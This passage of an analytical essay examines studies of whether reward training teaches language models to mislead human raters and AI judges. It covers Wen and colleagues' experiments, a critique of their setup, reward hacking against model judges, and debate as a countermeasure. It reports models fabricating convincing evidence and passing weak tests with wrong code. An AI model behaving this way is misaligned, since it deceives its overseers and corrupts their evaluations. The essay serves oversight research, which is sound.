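The ambiguity disappears if researchers know the base rate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right half the time. It defines "false trust" as the share of approved answers that were wrong. When participants saw arguments for and against each answer, they judged 57.3% of answers correct, and 40.9% of those were wrong. Since half of all answers were wrong, this implies a false-positive rate of 0.573 × 0.409/0.5, or 47%, and a false-negative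 rate of 32%. Training changes accuracy, so a before-and-after study has to measure the base rate for each version of the model.

### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues chose tasks for which they could determine whether each output was correct, whatever the raters thought of it. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answers. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

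They trained small models with three rewards. For question answering, a task-specific reward model predicted people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and a general one learned from users' votes between two models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest unit tests. This reward imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters' verdicts.

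The question-answering raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten computing and engineering students rated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. Raters in both groups earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output. They stated their confidence that the output was correct, and only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

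### Choosing questions by correctness

Wen and colleagues had the raters judge both models' outputs on 250 questions in each setting. They picked 200 of these at random from the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, keeping the two kinds balanced. The other 50 came from questions that only one model got right.

This mix differs from the natural one, so some results need reweighting. Suppose both models are right on 25% of all questions, both are wrong on 55%, and only one is right on 20%. These groups would make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the sample. If raters approve 80%, 30% and 50% of one model's outputs in the three groups, respectively, the raw approval rate is 54%. Weighting each group by its share of all questions gives the correct figure, 46.5%. Wen and colleagues used this kind of weighting for accuracy, approval and the raters' overall error rate.

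The false-positive rate on questions that both models got wrong can be calculated without weights, because those questions are a random sample of a single group. Weights would be necessary if the rate also included wrong outputs from the 50 questions that only one model got right.

Sampling by correctness preserves the error rates but distorts the share of approved outputs that are wrong, the opposite of what sampling by verdict does. If researchers drew 500 good and 500 wrong outputs from a large supply like the one in the 1,000-output example, raters would approve 450 of the good outputs and 150 of the wrong ones. The false-positive rate would still be 30%, but the share of approved outputs that are wrong would rise from 18.2% to 25%.

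### What changed after training

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' overall error rate | False-positive rate, both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any setting. In question answering, it started at about 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers.

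Each false-positive rate rests on about 100 questions. If each output was rated once, the margin of error on each rise is about 13 points, so the rises are clearly above zero but their size is uncertain. The overall error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. With only ten raters, the programming result barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the programming result, since raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them a little more.

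Raters might simply have become more lenient toward everything. The published figures allow a rough check, because the overall error rate adds wrong approvals to mistaken rejections, while approval minus accuracy subtracts one from the other. Hence

approved-and-wrong rate = (approval rate + error rate − accuracy) / 2

rejected-and-good rate = (error rate − approval rate + accuracy) / 2.

If accuracy didn't change at all, the approved-and-wrong rate rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general reward and 14 in programming. The rejected-and-good rate rose by about 5 points with the task-specific reward, fell by about 1 with the general reward and stayed about the same in programming. Each point of change in accuracy would shift these figures by half a point. If raters had become more lenient in general, they would have rejected far fewer good answers, and that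 didn't happen. With the task-specific reward, they also got worse at recognising good answers.

Judging by the raters' written comments, the trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers, while the initial model sometimes started out defending one choice and ended up defending the other. In programming, some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all the tests a rater wrote, while the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

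Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward and tested them on 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the larger increase. The comparison is harder to interpret for question answering because the control model wasn't rewarded for explaining itself well. Its arguments often left raters unsure, which counted as a rejection.

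Training for correctness can make outputs harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a model rewarded only for correct answers to maths problems began to write long solutions that eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. A rise in raters' errors therefore doesn't prove that rewarding a model for approval caused it.

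### Why count only questions that both models got wrong?

Training can raise the false-positive rate without making any answer more convincing. Suppose a model gets 400 questions wrong, half of them easy and half hard. Raters approve 20% of its wrong answers to easy questions and 40% of those to hard ones, so the false-positive rate is 30%. If training then corrects 150 of the easy errors and changes nothing else, raters approve 10 of the 50 remaining easy errors and 80 of the 200 hard ones. The false-positive rate rises to 90/250, or 36%.

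Counting only questions that both models got wrong avoids this problem, because the questions are the same before and after. In this example, the rate on the 250 shared errors is 36% both times. The comparison is even more closely controlled in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, which had only two options per question. When both models were wrong, they had chosen the same answer, and only their arguments differed.

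The restriction leaves out errors that training introduced or removed, and the introduced errors could be the most persuasive. It also makes the starting rate depend on the trained model. The 41.0% and 46.7% in the table are both for the same initial question-answering model, but on different sets of shared errors. Chance and differences between raters may also have contributed to the gap.

The estimated changes in the approved-and-wrong rate cover all outputs, so they give a rough idea of how much the restriction to shared errors matters. About half of the answers and 65% of the programs were wrong. Dividing the changes by these shares gives rises in the overall false-positive rate of about 22 points with the task-specific reward, 17 with the general reward and 22 in programming. The rises on shared errors were 24, 24 and 18 points. Given the margins of error, the two sets of figures agree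 reasonably well.

### What re-grading only the approvals would have found

Both models have the same number of wrong outputs on the shared errors, so that number cancels and approvals alone determine the ratio of their false-positive rates. The number of diseased patients likewise cancels when the same people take two diagnostic tests. The ratio is 65.1/41.0 = 1.6 for the task-specific reward, 1.5 for the general reward and 1.6 for programming.

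The shared errors are hard to find. Take 100 of them, with 41 approvals before training and 65 after, and suppose raters approved both models' answers on 30. On another 46, they approved one model's wrong answer and rejected the other's. Experts who saw only the approved answers couldn't tell whether those 46 rejected answers were also wrong, so they couldn't tell which questions belonged in the comparison.

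They could solve this by re-grading every approved answer. When an approved answer was wrong, they would also re-grade the other model's answer to the same question, even if raters had rejected it. They could skip the 24 questions on which raters rejected two wrong answers, because those questions add nothing to either count. This would give the ratio, but not the rates themselves.

Experts could also have ignored the pairing and compared all of each model's wrong approvals. That would have given roughly the right ratio in this study because accuracy barely changed, a fact known only from the answer key.

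### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue that flaws in the training setup probably inflated the effect. Wen and colleagues' code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training, which, according to GPT-4o, left 86% to 88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward models received no passages at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check its answers, but a plausible argument could still earn a high score. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

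They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and full passages for both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The first point is somewhat persuasive for small developers. The second is harder to accept when the result is presented as a consequence of standard training, because even the study's hurried raters could see the passage. The programming experiment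 is more reliable. Its inputs were also cut in roughly a third of cases, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if that explained most of the effect.

The raters did approve more of these trained models' wrong outputs. The critique concerns what caused this rise in false-positive rates. The corrected experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't show how better training would affect their error rates. In that experiment, a rise in reward alongside a fall in accuracy counts as reward hacking, but a model can become more accurate and more misleading at the same time.

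In the corrected experiment, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. If the false-positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, the approved-and-wrong rate would have fallen from 24% to 20%. Experts who re-graded only the approvals would have seen an improvement. Training probably teaches a model to mislead less when correct answers can earn the reward, but only a new study with raters could show how much less.

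### Later experiments with AI judges

Several experiments in 2026 replaced the human raters with language models and kept an answer key hidden from them. These experiments are cheaper to run, but they can't show how people would have responded.

Zhou had a model answer grade-school maths problems, judge its own answers and train on its own verdicts. The setup suppressed written reasoning to keep accuracy low. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, and its false-negative rate stayed at about 4%. These rates imply that the share of approved answers that were wrong rose only from about 72% to 79%, because most approved answers were wrong from the start. Experts who re-graded only approved answers would have seen just this modest rise, even though the judge had almost stopped catching errors. When Zhou rewarded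 correct answers instead, the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on similar problems against judges of various sizes. Accuracy fell with some judges and held steady with others, so the base rate of wrong answers changed by different amounts. These are four of the twelve pairings:

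| Judge's size (parameters) | Trained model's size | Accuracy | Judge's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 61% → 61% | 22% → 54% |

With the smallest judge, wrong answers became about 1.4 times as common and the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 2.2, so wrong approvals roughly tripled. This figure is approximate because Wang measured accuracy on test questions and false-positive rates on training questions. With the largest judge, accuracy ended where it began, so the whole increase in wrong approvals came from the rise in the judge's false-positive rate.

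Flat accuracy can have causes other than the judge. Wang also trained both models on the true answers. The larger one gained about 5 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so its accuracy might have stayed flat under any reward.

Wang measures the effect by the share of previously caught errors that now get through:

(FPR after − FPR before) / (1 − FPR before).

For Wen and colleagues' raters, this measure is 41% with the task-specific reward, 44% with the general reward and 26% in programming. Programming had the highest ratio of false-positive rates, at 1.62, but it has the lowest percentage here because its raters caught more errors to begin with. Unlike the ratio, this measure requires the actual false-positive rates, so researchers can't calculate it from approvals alone.

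Marking answers against a key still produced some errors. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted but the key had marked wrong, and found that the marking program had misread 17 of them. Twelve of the 17 came from a single pairing of model and judge, and such errors can distort a comparison between models. Wang checked only accepted answers, so the check doesn't measure how often the program misread rejected ones.

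Two papers test whether it helps to have a second model argue against the answer before the judge decides, a method called debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate reduced the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points compared with hearing only the answer's defender. The false-negative rate barely changed, so judges became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, not just stricter. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate during training and found that the model's accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas with an ordinary judge accuracy fell while reward kept rising.

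A judge that approves correct outputs more often than incorrect ones should approve fewer outputs as accuracy falls, as the raters did in the less accurate scenario above. If approval rises instead, at least one of the judge's error rates must have changed. Researchers can use this warning sign only if they know the accuracy of all outputs, including the rejected ones.

### Re-grading without an answer key

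Most tasks people give language models have no answer key, so experts have to judge whether the outputs are correct. In the scenario with more convincing errors, raters reject 340 outputs before training and 160 after. If experts re-graded the approvals and a random 100 rejections from each version of the model, the change in the false-positive rate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, easily small enough to detect a rise from 30% to 60%.

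Good outputs make up 18% of the rejections before training but 50% afterwards, so reusing the first sample of rejections for the trained model would give a false-positive rate of 48% instead of 60%.

Experts should also solve each problem before they read the model's output, so that the output doesn't persuade them. In one of Zhou's tests, a judge model asked to recompute the answer while looking at a proposed one still approved 72% of wrong answers. It approved only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The precaution makes sense even if experts are less suggestible than that model.

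These samples give each model's overall error rate, but the two models may have erred on different questions. To compare them on shared errors, experts need both models' outputs on the same questions, chosen without regard to the raters' verdicts. Suppose the initial model also got wrong all 200 questions that the trained model got wrong. A random 500 of the 1,000 questions would then contain about 100 shared errors, as many as Wen and colleagues had. Experts could re-grade the trained model's 500 outputs first, then the initial model's outputs on the roughly 100 questions that the trained model got wrong. They would re-grade about 600 outputs in total, and at each step they would have to include the outputs that raters rejected.
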